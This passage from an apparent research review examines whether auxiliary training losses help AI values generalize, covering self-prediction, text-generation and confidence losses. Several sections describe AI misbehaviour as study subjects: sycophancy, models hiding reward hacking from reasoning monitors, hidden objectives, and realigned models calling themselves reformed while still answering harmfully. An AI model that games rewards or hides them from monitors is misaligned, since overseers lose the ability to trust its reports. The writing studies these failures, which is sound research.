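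Even if self-prediction is what made the networks simpler, the experiments don't show that it gave them better values. Simpler networks may generalize better to similar data, but they can have any disposition. In the two-feature example, the honest weights (1, 0) and the sycophantic weights (0, 1) are equally simple by both measures.

### Networks that predict their own attention

Graziano, one of Premakumar's co-authors, is known for the attention schema theory, the idea that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention and uses it to understand other people's. In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) tested a version of this idea in transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Attention in a transformer is a set of numbers that determine how strongly each part of the input influences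 the processing of the others. Liu and colleagues had earlier found that groups of networks coordinated better on visual tasks when each network had learned to predict its own attention.

Farrell and colleagues first trained networks to sort photographs. Some networks also learned an attention schema, meaning they learned to predict their own attention, with 5% of the total loss weight on that task. The researchers then recorded each network's attention patterns, made scrambled copies, and trained other networks to tell the real patterns from the scrambled ones. Networks with an attention schema were better at this, and their own patterns were easier for others to recognize. In a later experiment, pairs of networks had to predict each other to paint a scene together, and they also did better with an attention schema. Another test indicated that extra complexity alone did not explain the gains.

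The benefit is harder to attribute to the added loss itself, because the networks with an attention schema had an extra module that both predicted their attention and revised it. The benefit may come from the revision. More importantly, the painting networks shared a goal, and the experiment tested whether they could coordinate. An agent that predicts others well could also use that ability to exploit them.

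### Predictable in which direction?

A short calculation shows why self-prediction might change a language model's values, and why the change could be for the worse. Suppose a model flatters users with probability p and must predict whether it will do so on each occasion. Even if it knows p exactly, its average cross-entropy is

$$-p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p).$$

This loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1. If training can alter the behavior as well as the prediction, it lowers the loss by pushing p toward 0 or 1, whichever is closer. A model that flatters 20% of the time would stop flattering, and one that flatters 80% of the time would always flatter.

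That pressure exists only if the gradient of the prediction loss reaches the behavior, as it reached the activations in Premakumar and colleagues' networks. Researchers who train language models to predict themselves normally record the model's answers first and use them as labels. This training can change behavior only as a side effect, through the parameters that produce both the predictions and the ordinary answers.

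### Predicting one answer or a general tendency

In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues fine-tuned language models to predict properties of their own responses, such as the second word, without writing out the responses. They interpreted the results as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can have information about its own behavior that an outside observer can't easily get.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can predict their own broader tendencies. For instance, they asked models how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure in various exam subjects, then compared the predictions with measured rates. Across nine evaluations and twelve models, the average correlation between predicted and measured rates was only 0.04. Showing a model the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but asking the same model about "capable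 AI agents in general" gave 0.28. The one clear effect of asking models about themselves was on evaluations of harmful behavior, where they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent.

Blandfort and Pawar then tried to train self-knowledge into four model families. One method followed Binder and colleagues, using 30,000 examples that each asked about the model's next response to a single prompt:

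| Model | Accuracy on its own next response | Correlation for its own tendencies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

Always guessing the most common answer would be correct 38–43% of the time. All four models learned to predict single responses, but this barely made them more accurate about how they behave across situations.

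The other method trained on tendencies directly. The model saw several questions on one topic and had to say how many out of 100 similar questions it would answer with "yes". The label was its previously measured rate. To test the result on new topics, Blandfort and Pawar used the acquiescence gap, which is how much more often a model endorses a behavior when "yes" is the endorsing answer than when "no" is. The first three columns of figures are correlations with the model's predictions:

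| Model | Before training | After, with its new behavior | After, with its old behavior | Average change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 27 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 5 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 12 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 4 points |

The training improved the descriptions but also changed the behavior they described. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem, since retraining on new labels could change the behavior again. They conclude that Llama partly describes the model it used to be. Their table, read as labeled, shows this for Qwen instead, while Llama's predictions fit its new behavior better. They also say that models whose behavior changed less came closer to their training targets, but DeepSeek changed least and had the poorest match. Given these inconsistencies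 and the sample of four models, the change in behavior is better supported than the comparisons between models.

It is unclear whether a value changed. The acquiescence gap measures a habit of saying yes, and there was no comparison with fine-tuning on unrelated numbers, which might have shifted the habit just as much. A test of discrimination in decisions hints at a broader change, because the average behavior of other models became a better predictor of the trained model's behavior in three of the four families. But this is a correlation across cases, so it shows that the pattern of decisions became more typical, not whether the models discriminated more or less.

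The gains in self-knowledge were also narrow. On the discrimination test, self-reports improved by more than the shift toward typical behavior could explain, but they did not improve consistently on sycophancy or on predicting which exam subjects a model would find hard. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model computes its next answer within a single forward pass, so training only has to connect that information to a report. But no single pass contains the model's rate of flattery across thousands of conversations, so training can only teach it to associate a type of question with a number. They present this as a hypothesis and propose looking for the rates in the activations of an open model.

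This distinction may also explain more favorable results elsewhere. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that models without special training generally predicted their own outputs better than other models could. Most of the tasks concerned single outputs, such as a particular word in the next response, but one involved values. GPT 5.2 had to predict, without reasoning, what it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning. Its predictions matched its eventual choices more closely than its immediate answers to the dilemmas did. A model may thus be able to partly predict its decision in one dilemma and still be unable to describe its values in general.

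### Explanations that keep up with behavior

A fixed set of self-descriptions goes out of date as training changes the model, so a model might be expected to learn an outdated account of itself. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that it often doesn't. They trained Qwen3-8B to explain what influenced its answers. In one task, an exam question came with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the model had to say whether removing the hint would change its answer, and to what. Running the original model with and without the hint supplied the correct explanations. The loss was

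$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(e \mid q)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)\,\Vert\,p_\theta(y\mid x))\big].$$

The first term trains the model to give explanation e when asked question q about its behavior. The second is a KL penalty on the model's ordinary answers y.

The answers still changed somewhat, and the explanations changed with them. Where the old and new behavior called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation fit the new behavior better 79% of the time for exam hints, 82% for moral judgments of stories from Reddit, and 63% for whether the model would refuse a request from users with different stated roles. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. Without the KL penalty, it disappeared and the explanations fit the old behavior better. On the exam task, a penalty weight of about 0.005 was enough to produce it.

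The researchers copied activations from one prompt into another at many points in the network to test whether answers and explanations shared the same computation. Changes that shifted the answer also tended to shift the explanation. The correlation was 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty and 0.53 in the model trained without it.

Guo and colleagues think coupling occurs when the training explanations remain mostly correct for the model as it changes. When they generated new labels at every step and deliberately made some wrong, coupling appeared if at least 70% were right and collapsed at 60%. But training Qwen on explanations of a Llama model's behavior also produced coupling, though these matched Qwen's own explanations only 53% of the time. Accuracy fell from 88% to 69%, but the explanations still fit Qwen's behavior best. Random errors may do more harm than another model's consistent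 differences. The researchers also acknowledge that varying the learning rate produced evidence against their account.

In the more practical test, Guo and colleagues trained the model on other data at the same time. The model learned answers to nonsense questions with no explanations attached, then correctly explained the effect of hints on 90.5% of those questions and on 79.8% of new ones. In other runs, they added ordinary training data, including the kind of warm, empathetic dialogue that makes models more sycophantic. The model's explanations again changed to match its new behavior.

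In these experiments, other training changed the model's disposition, and its explanations changed with it. Those explanations could help a developer notice that a model has become sycophantic, but they wouldn't make it less so. The KL penalty was meant to stop explanation training from altering the answers. The researchers' measure of drift counts any changed answer, so it doesn't show whether explanation training by itself made the model more or less sycophantic.

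### Better predictions with little sign of changed behavior

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) trained models on a wider range of questions, such as whether an edit to a prompt would change the answer or how likely the model was to answer correctly. Even frontier models make simple mistakes on such questions. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that their answer to a mathematics problem would stay the same if a misleading fact were inserted. When the researchers inserted it, GPT-5.5 switched to a wrong answer in nine of ten attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten.

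Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning, rewarding predictions that matched the model's recorded behavior. They measured how much better these predictions were than those of a simple rule based only on the model's overall pattern of behavior. For example, if a model changes its answer in 5% of cases, always predicting no change would be right 95% of the time but get no credit. On this measure, training on all the question types together improved the predictions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on datasets not used in training.

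Training on one type of question often improved performance on others, but not consistently. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data did worse, and its performance collapsed on question types outside the training set. A harder version of the task used long conversations about 20 alignment-related behaviors, such as self-preservation. The model had to predict how a judge would score its conduct after the conversation was edited. Training on this version improved two of the models' results on the original benchmark but worsened Qwen3-8B's.

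The training probably taught the models to predict language models in general. A trained Qwen model predicted Llama's behavior better than a trained Llama model did, although Qwen and GPT-OSS had an advantage in predicting themselves on one task.

Here the description seems to have changed much more than the behavior. Zeng and colleagues computed most labels only once, reasoning that their updates were small and left much of the model's behavior intact. Recomputing the labels during training didn't significantly change the results. This evidence is indirect because it doesn't measure any particular disposition before and after training, and Blandfort and Pawar's larger shifts show that stable behavior can't be assumed.

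### When a misaligned model calls itself harmful

A model's self-descriptions can also change when it isn't trained on them. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, the researchers asked the models to rate themselves on traits such as good or evil, and scored the harmfulness of the models' responses to provocative prompts. Both scales run from 0 to 1.

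Before fine-tuning, the models averaged 0.07 for harmfulness and 0.04 for self-rated misalignment. Training on wrong trivia raised these scores to 0.71 and 0.62. Training on correct trivia then lowered self-ratings to 0.14, but harmfulness only to 0.43. Most of that gap came from the two smaller models, while the largest model's harmfulness fell to 0.18. The harmfulness score is stricter than the self-rating because it uses the worst of ten responses to each prompt, but the two were almost equal before fine-tuning.

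These results seem to conflict with Blandfort and Pawar's, but the tests differ. Vaugrante and colleagues compared versions of a model that had become drastically better or worse, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked where a given model would misbehave most. A model that has learned to play a villain may call itself evil as part of the role, without examining its own behavior. After realignment, a model can also describe itself as reformed while still giving harmful answers, which is a risk for any method that trains self-descriptions.

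### The missing test

No study appears to have directly tested whether self-prediction helps values generalize. Such a test would add a self-prediction loss while teaching a model a value, then measure whether the value carries over to new domains or whether a harmful lesson spreads less.

Azarbal and colleagues' sycophancy experiment would be a convenient starting point. While training the model to find common divisors, researchers could also train it to predict whether its answer would change if the user proposed a different number. As a control, they could shuffle the correct predictions among the questions, as Caruana did with laboratory results, or train the model to predict a different model's answers. The added loss might not reduce sycophancy, because a sycophantic model can satisfy it perfectly by correctly predicting that its answer would change.

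### Teaching a model to admit faults

In self-report training, a model learns to disclose what it has done or is trying to do, and this honesty might carry over to other settings. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) provides some evidence that it does. The researchers fine-tuned models on 770 examples to admit their own factual errors. They then used the system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation) to give the models hidden objectives to pursue in complex tasks. Afterwards, an interrogator questioned the models over several turns.

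The trained models' answers revealed almost perfectly whether they had a hidden objective and what it was. Without the training, interrogation almost never worked. Monitoring by another language model also failed, as did writing the start of the model's reply for it. The trained models still disclosed the objective when instructed to keep it secret, including when the instructions supplied a false objective to offer instead.

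This disposition spread well beyond its training data, from admitting factual mistakes to revealing secret aims. But it was candor under questioning, and a model can pursue a harmful objective and admit it only afterward. The model could also read its objectives in the prompt. An aim built into the weights by earlier training might be harder to report, particularly if it is a general tendency, since Blandfort and Pawar's models described such tendencies badly.

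The incentives in reinforcement learning suggest why a model can learn to report its behavior honestly without behaving better. Suppose a model earns one point for an accurate report, whatever it did. It gets the same point for cheating and admitting it as for behaving well and saying so. The reward for reporting therefore gives it no direct reason to stop cheating, and the task reward may still favor cheating. If the developer instead deducts points for admitted cheating, the model can avoid the deduction either by behaving better or by not admitting that it cheated.

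### Training pressure on a model's reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a model learned not to mention reward hacking in its written reasoning. Developers often read this reasoning for signs of reward hacking. The training acted directly on the reasoning, so it could change what the model wrote there. The run was not part of any production model, so the results don't describe Gemini 4 Argon itself.

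During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while hacks the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the run by the language in the reasoning would have seen a large improvement, even though the behavior had become worse. The comparison run links the pressure on the reasoning to the drop in mentions, but doesn't establish that the pressure caused the increase in hacking.

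The size of the effect may vary between developers. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) points out that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what appears in their reasoning, which could make it easier for Gemini models to learn to leave things out.

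## Do reconstruction, text-generation and confidence losses help learned preferences carry over?

A reconstruction loss trains a model to rebuild its input from the same internal representation it uses for its main task. The targets come from the input, rather than from the model itself as in self-prediction losses. In a language model, the reconstruction loss is usually a text-generation loss, which trains the model to predict the next token in some body of text and is used alongside the main loss.

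Such a loss preserves information that the model might discard if trained only on the main task, but it doesn't specify which information the model should value. In the two-feature example, a reconstruction loss couldn't rule out the sycophantic weights. It can make a later correction easier, though, because if a network has kept both features, one more labeled example could change how it weighs them without it having to relearn either.

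Large models can also have information without using it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned large models on often incorrect labels from much weaker ones. They then used correct labels to train a linear classifier on the large models' frozen activations. The classifier was right 78% of the time on average, noticeably more often than the fine-tuned models themselves.

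Developers first added text-generation losses to chat model training to preserve skills, not to change how values generalize. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), a forerunner of ChatGPT, got worse at tasks such as reading comprehension and translation during reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI reduced this decline by adding a term that rewarded the model for predicting text like that in its original training data.

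### Reward models that can still write

A reward model scores responses, and it learns from pairs in which people preferred one response to the other. Since it only ranks responses, it is a very simple case of a trained value. Developers usually make one by replacing a language model's final layer, which predicts the next token, with a new layer that outputs a score. This new layer, or head, starts with random weights, and training through it can distort the features the model had learned from text.

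Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the old head as well. Both heads read the same representation, and the old one continues to practice generating text. If r is the score, y⁺ the preferred response, y⁻ the rejected one and σ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the loss in their default version is

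$$L = -(1-\alpha)\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big) - \alpha\log\sigma\big(\beta\log p(y^+\mid x)\big).$$

The first term trains the model to score the preferred response higher. The second raises the probability p that the old head assigns to that response. The default settings are α = 0.01 and β = 0.1.

The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on different amounts of preference data. They tested it on held-out pairs from the same source and on two outside sets: HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and human preferences between responses to MT-Bench questions. The figures are percentages of pairs ranked correctly:

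| Training pairs | Method | Same source | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Reward loss only | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Average of three reward models | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| 400,000 | With text generation | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| 40,000 | Reward loss only | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Average of three reward models | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| 40,000 | With text generation | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
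| 8,000 | Reward loss only | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | With text generation | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |

The gains on HHH-Alignment were two to six times as large as those on data from the same source as the training data. Training on 40,000 pairs with the added loss gave better results on both outside tests than training on 400,000 pairs without it. This is good evidence that an auxiliary loss can help a learned preference carry over to new kinds of text.

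The 8,000-pair experiment also supports the idea that ordinary training distorts useful features. When the language model was frozen and only the new head was trained, it scored 62.2% on data from the same source, worse than ordinary training, but 68.8% on HHH-Alignment, where ordinary training scored 65.1%. With more data, ordinary training beat the frozen model on HHH-Alignment too.

The gains were less even on RewardBench, a broader test of reward models. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on 400,000 pairs, a version with a simpler score head raised the average from 76.3% to 79.5%. Most of the gain came from reasoning, which rose from 69.5% to 79.2%, while safety fell slightly, from 86.7% to 86.3%. With 40,000 pairs, safety improved from 74.7% to 81.5%, so at least for this model, the loss helped with safety judgments only when preference data were scarce.

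### What the text loss adds

The supervised loss on preferred responses preserves the model's ability to write, but it also shows the model again which responses people liked. Yang and colleagues separated these effects in a version that trained the old head on ordinary text from web pages, books and scientific papers.

With 400,000 pairs, applying the text-generation loss to ordinary text worked about as well as applying it to preferred responses, scoring 79.2% on HHH-Alignment. With 40,000 pairs, ordinary text scored 74.5%, halfway between the reward loss alone (70.3%) and the default method (78.7%). So in the smaller experiment, about half the gain came from continuing to train the model to generate text of any kind, and the rest depended on using text from the preference data, either because that text resembles the test material or because it repeats the preferences being taught.

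Adding a second loss term that taught the same preferences was not enough by itself to improve the result. When the researchers replaced the text loss with a term that only raised the scores of preferred responses, the HHH-Alignment result with 40,000 pairs was 70.0%, no better than with the reward loss alone.

The weight matters a great deal. A whole response might have a log-probability of −100, and at such values the second term in the formula is almost exactly β times ordinary cross-entropy summed over the response, so the default settings amount to a weight of about 0.001 on cross-entropy. When Yang and colleagues used cross-entropy directly with 40,000 pairs, a weight of 0.001 gave 80.7% on HHH-Alignment, while 0.005 gave 72.4%.

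They also offer a theoretical argument for the text loss. Imagine an adversary that writes responses to get high scores while a KL penalty with weight β keeps it close to a reference model. Its best strategy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The most the adversary can gain, after subtracting its penalty, is β log Z. Solving the equation for the score gives

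$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

If preferred responses have an average score of zero, the average of β log Z equals minus the average of the first term on those responses. Limiting the adversary's gain then means raising the probability π* assigns to the preferred responses, as a supervised text loss does.

But π* is defined by the scores, and computing Z would require summing over all possible responses. Yang and colleagues therefore train the old head instead of π*. That head's probabilities need not match π*, so the argument is a reason to try the method, but doesn't guarantee that it works.

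### Training a chat model against the scores

A reward model is mainly used to train another model, which may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. To test for this, Yang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on the entire preference dataset, as a stand-in for human judgment. It labeled 20,000 pairs, which they used to train new reward models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. They then had a small Gemma chat model write up to 405 responses to each prompt, and kept the one that a new reward model scored highest. When the new 7-billion-parameter models were used to choose responses, the stand-in's score for those responses rose by about 1.5 if the models had been trained with the text loss and 0.5 if they had not.

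The flaws appeared sooner under reinforcement learning. With ordinary reward models, the stand-in's score began to fall early in training while the reward kept rising, but with the text loss both rose together. GPT-4o compared the resulting chat models on 100 prompts and preferred the one trained with the 7-billion-parameter text-loss reward model on 73 and the other on 21. However, these runs used no KL penalty, which developers normally rely on to limit this kind of exploitation, so the advantage might be smaller in practice.

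This comes close to testing a chat model's dispositions, and the sample responses contain hints of a disposition. A model trained against one of the comparison reward models declined to explain how to fly a simple kite. But Yang and colleagues measured overall quality, not whether honesty or caution carried over to new situations. Kaczér and colleagues and Azarbal and colleagues did measure dispositions in chat models, after mixing safe examples into harmful fine-tuning data. The two groups disagreed about how well this worked, and their added examples demonstrated good behavior, so they did more than preserve the model's ability to generate text.

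### Learning from a weaker teacher

Using text-generation losses assumes that the preference labels are mostly right. Burns and colleagues studied what happens when labels are unreliable, because people may one day have to supervise models whose work they can't reliably check. As an analogy, they used a small language model to label data for a much larger one.

The small model first learns a task from correct labels, then labels new examples, including some incorrectly. The large model, called the student, trains on those labels. For comparison, another copy of the large model trains on correct labels, which gives the ceiling. The main measure is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

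$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}.$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 50%. A student that copied all of its teacher's answers, including the mistakes, would have a PGR of 0%.

The researchers used base models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language datasets, chess puzzles and the preference data behind ChatGPT's reward models. Students nearly always outperformed their teachers, but on the preference data they usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Recovery improved by 10 to 20 points when the student was first trained to generate the dataset's responses. This training included the responses that people ranked worst and didn't use the rankings, so it couldn't directly teach the student what people preferred. Some of the responses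 came from people or stronger models, though, so the text may still have taught the student something useful.

### Rewarding the student's own confidence

On the language datasets, the most successful method was an auxiliary confidence loss. Each example is a yes-or-no question. Let f be the student's probability of "yes" and w the teacher's. Let f̂ be the student's current answer turned into a firm one, 1 if f is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. With CE(a, f) standing for the cross-entropy of prediction f against target a, the loss is

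$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(w, f) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat{f}, f) = \mathrm{CE}\big((1-\alpha)w + \alpha\hat{f},\; f\big).$$

The second form shows that the student trains on a blend of its teacher's answer and its own. The threshold moves so that the student answers "yes" to half of each batch, since the datasets have equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. Over the first fifth of training, the weight α rises from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others.

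Suppose the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, which is above the threshold, and the teacher gives it 0.1. The target depends on α:

| α | Target for "yes" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.775 |

At 0.5 or above, the target can't fall on the teacher's side, however confident the teacher is. The teacher's label can make the student less confident, but it can't directly reverse the student's answer. Reversals have to come from early training, what the student learns on other examples, or shifts in the threshold.

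With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. The students also copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes. Early stopping probably can't explain most of the gain. When Burns and colleagues stopped ordinary training at the best point, judged by correct labels that a developer might not have, it improved by only about 15 points for large gaps between teacher and student.

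Smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than with ordinary training, and the loss didn't help on every dataset. Four of the 22 datasets cover ethics (justice, duty, virtue and utilitarian judgments) and would be the most relevant to values. But the paper's plots number the datasets instead of naming them, so readers can't tell how the loss performed on those four.

Several other auxiliary objectives did less well in preliminary tests. Losses that only pushed predictions away from 50% were generally worse, and they failed when one answer was much more common than the other. A consistency loss that penalized different answers to rewordings of the same question did not improve results on the datasets tried, and neither did stronger penalties on large weights. The researchers did not tune these methods carefully, so the results don't rule them out.

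### Smaller gains in later tests

Later studies found the confidence loss much less reliable. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested it with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student on three of the same language datasets. The figures are accuracies:

| Teacher and dataset | Teacher alone | Ordinary training | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 64.7% | 77.9% | 82.2% |
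| GPT-2, BoolQ | 64.9% | 65.9% | 62.2% |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 67.2% | 72.0% | 73.4% |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 83.8% | 88.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 78.9% | 80.9% | 82.5% |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 79.1% | 81.4% | 81.3% |

On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the student with the weaker teacher was less accurate than that teacher. Burns and colleagues, by contrast, had found the loss most useful when the gap between the models was large. Perhaps the student was often wrong early in training and the loss reinforced its mistakes.

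Lang and colleagues propose trusting the student more selectively. They train it to predict whether it knows the answer to a question, using a separate science dataset with correct labels. The student then learns from its own answer if it probably knows the correct one, and otherwise from the teacher's answer, adjusted toward the labels of similar questions. This method beat the confidence loss in all six comparisons. However, much of its improvement over ordinary training came from the extra training. With the Qwen teacher, learning to make these predictions without using them to choose labels gave three quarters of that improvement on SciQ, two thirds on BoolQ and about a third on CosmosQA.

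Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the confidence loss on preference data, which are closer to the question of values. In *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, they trained GPT-2 models to recognize the more harmless of two responses and report a modest improvement from the loss. They used a mild version of the method, with α = 0.2, at which a confident teacher's label can still outweigh the student's own prediction.

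*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared the loss with ordinary training on six pairs of GPT-2 and Qwen models. On harmlessness data, the loss lowered accuracy in five of the six pairs, by at most 0.4 points. Ordinary training already reached 93–96% there, so the loss had little room to help. On helpfulness data, it raised accuracy in all six pairs, by 0.04 to 1.7 points, with the largest gains for the 14-billion-parameter student.

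### When confidence should help

Xu and colleagues also have a theory of why a confident student can outperform its teacher. Averaged over questions and training runs, and with cross-entropy against the correct answers as the measure of error, their result is equivalent to

$$\text{error}_{\text{student}} \le \text{error}_{\text{teacher}} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{student}\,\Vert\,\text{teacher}) + \varepsilon.$$

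The middle term measures how much the student's predictions differ from its teacher's. It equals a cross-entropy minus the entropy, or uncertainty, of the student's predictions. If the cross-entropy stays the same, the bound on the student's error is therefore lower when its predictions are more certain.

The inequality is useful only when ε is small, and ε depends partly on the student's own error. For example, if the teacher gives the correct answer to a question a probability of 0.6, its error is 0.51. A student that gives it 0.9 has an error of 0.11 and satisfies the inequality even if ε is zero. A student that gives it 0.1 disagrees with the teacher more strongly, but its error is 2.30, and the inequality holds only if ε is at least 2.34. So the theory favors confidence when ε is small, but making a student confident doesn't ensure that it is. Xu and colleagues show that ε is zero when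 the student matches a kind of average over the teachers that could have produced it, but developers usually can't compute that average.

### Errors and lessons look alike

When a supervisor disagrees with a model, the supervisor may be making a mistake or may be showing the model what it is meant to learn. *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that separates the two. Weak models answered questions in the style of a pirate, often with factual errors. For example, one named the wrong actor as the star of a film about Billy the Kid. The goal was for a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to learn the style without the errors.

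The researchers couldn't use the confidence loss itself, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't allow custom losses. As a substitute, they gave each training question two answers, one from the weak teacher and one from the strong model. They compared this with bootstrapping, in which the weak model teaches GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 then teaches GPT-4o-mini. They also tried refinement, in which the strong model sees some of the weak model's answers in its prompt, infers the style, and writes new answers to train on. GPT-4o scored the results from 1 to 10, and these are averages over four weak teachers:

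| Method | Content, TruthfulQA | Style, TruthfulQA | Content, AlpacaEval | Style, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Two answers per question | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 |
| Refinement | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |

Giving the model its own answers as well as the teacher's preserved its accuracy but lost much of the teacher's style. Bootstrapping had the opposite result. Refinement did best overall because its training answers combined the teacher's style with the stronger model's knowledge.

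Somerstep and colleagues expected this trade-off. In a simplified linear model, they pull the student toward its original behavior with strength η and show that its average squared error is at least

$$\frac{e_w^2 + \eta^2 e_0^2}{(1+\eta)^2},$$

plus another term that is never negative. Here e_w is the teacher's systematic error, and e₀ is the original model's distance from the desired behavior. With η = 0, the student inherits the teacher's errors. With a very large η, it keeps its old behavior and learns nothing. If both errors are 1, the best choice is η = 1, and the bound is still 0.5.

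The substitute's second answer always comes from the original model, whereas the confidence loss uses the student's current predictions. This makes the substitute's effect more like that of a KL penalty with λ = 1, which would favor using the pirate style about half the time. The confidence loss might instead reinforce the style if the student picked it up while α was still low. The experiment is therefore good evidence about holding a model to its original answers, but weaker evidence about the confidence loss.

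Somerstep and colleagues also argue that a student should have to beat the strong model without fine-tuning, not just its teacher, and they fault the original study by Burns and colleagues for leaving out that comparison. Burns and colleagues did include it for chess, where students with very weak teachers sometimes did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. This supports the objection, because it shows that a student can beat a weak teacher and still be worse than it would have been without fine-tuning.

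The confidence loss treats disagreements about facts and values the same way. In the example with a target of 0.775, the student and teacher might disagree about chemistry, where the stronger model is more likely to be right, or about whether to flatter a user, where a more capable model doesn't necessarily have better judgment. The target is the same in both cases, so a capable model that firmly prefers flattery would keep most of its confidence in that preference. A developer could apply the loss only to factual questions and use the supervisor's labels alone for the dispositions that need to change, but many real requests involve both.

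## Is the gain due to the loss or to the data?

Somerstep and colleagues couldn't use the confidence loss on GPT-4o-mini, so they imitated it by giving the model two answers to every training question. Auxiliary losses usually come with their own prompts and target answers, and a developer could often get a similar effect by adding those to the training data. When a model improves, it is therefore hard to tell whether the loss or the data caused the improvement.

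Loss and data are hardest to separate in the consistency method BCT, which uses ordinary cross-entropy and so is as much a dataset as an objective. A KL penalty looks more like a change to the loss, but one direction of the KL has the same average gradient as cross-entropy on responses sampled from the reference model. In the two-feature example, adding a second labeled example led to the same weights as the helpful consistency loss.

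The difference matters because a developer who uses a commercial fine-tuning service may be able to change only the data. Any added training needs a set of prompts, a target for each prompt, and a measure of how far the model's output is from the target. Only the measure is purely a matter of the loss, and most experiments that change it also change the prompts or targets.

### An automated search for fixes

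The most direct attempt to separate the effect of the loss from that of the data is part of a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). They built automated researchers (AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8) to reduce ten faults, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with jailbreaks, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each proposed method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The rules banned benchmark data and answers copied from a stronger model, and a monitor checked the code.

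For each of three to five benchmarks, the researchers computed the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}.$$

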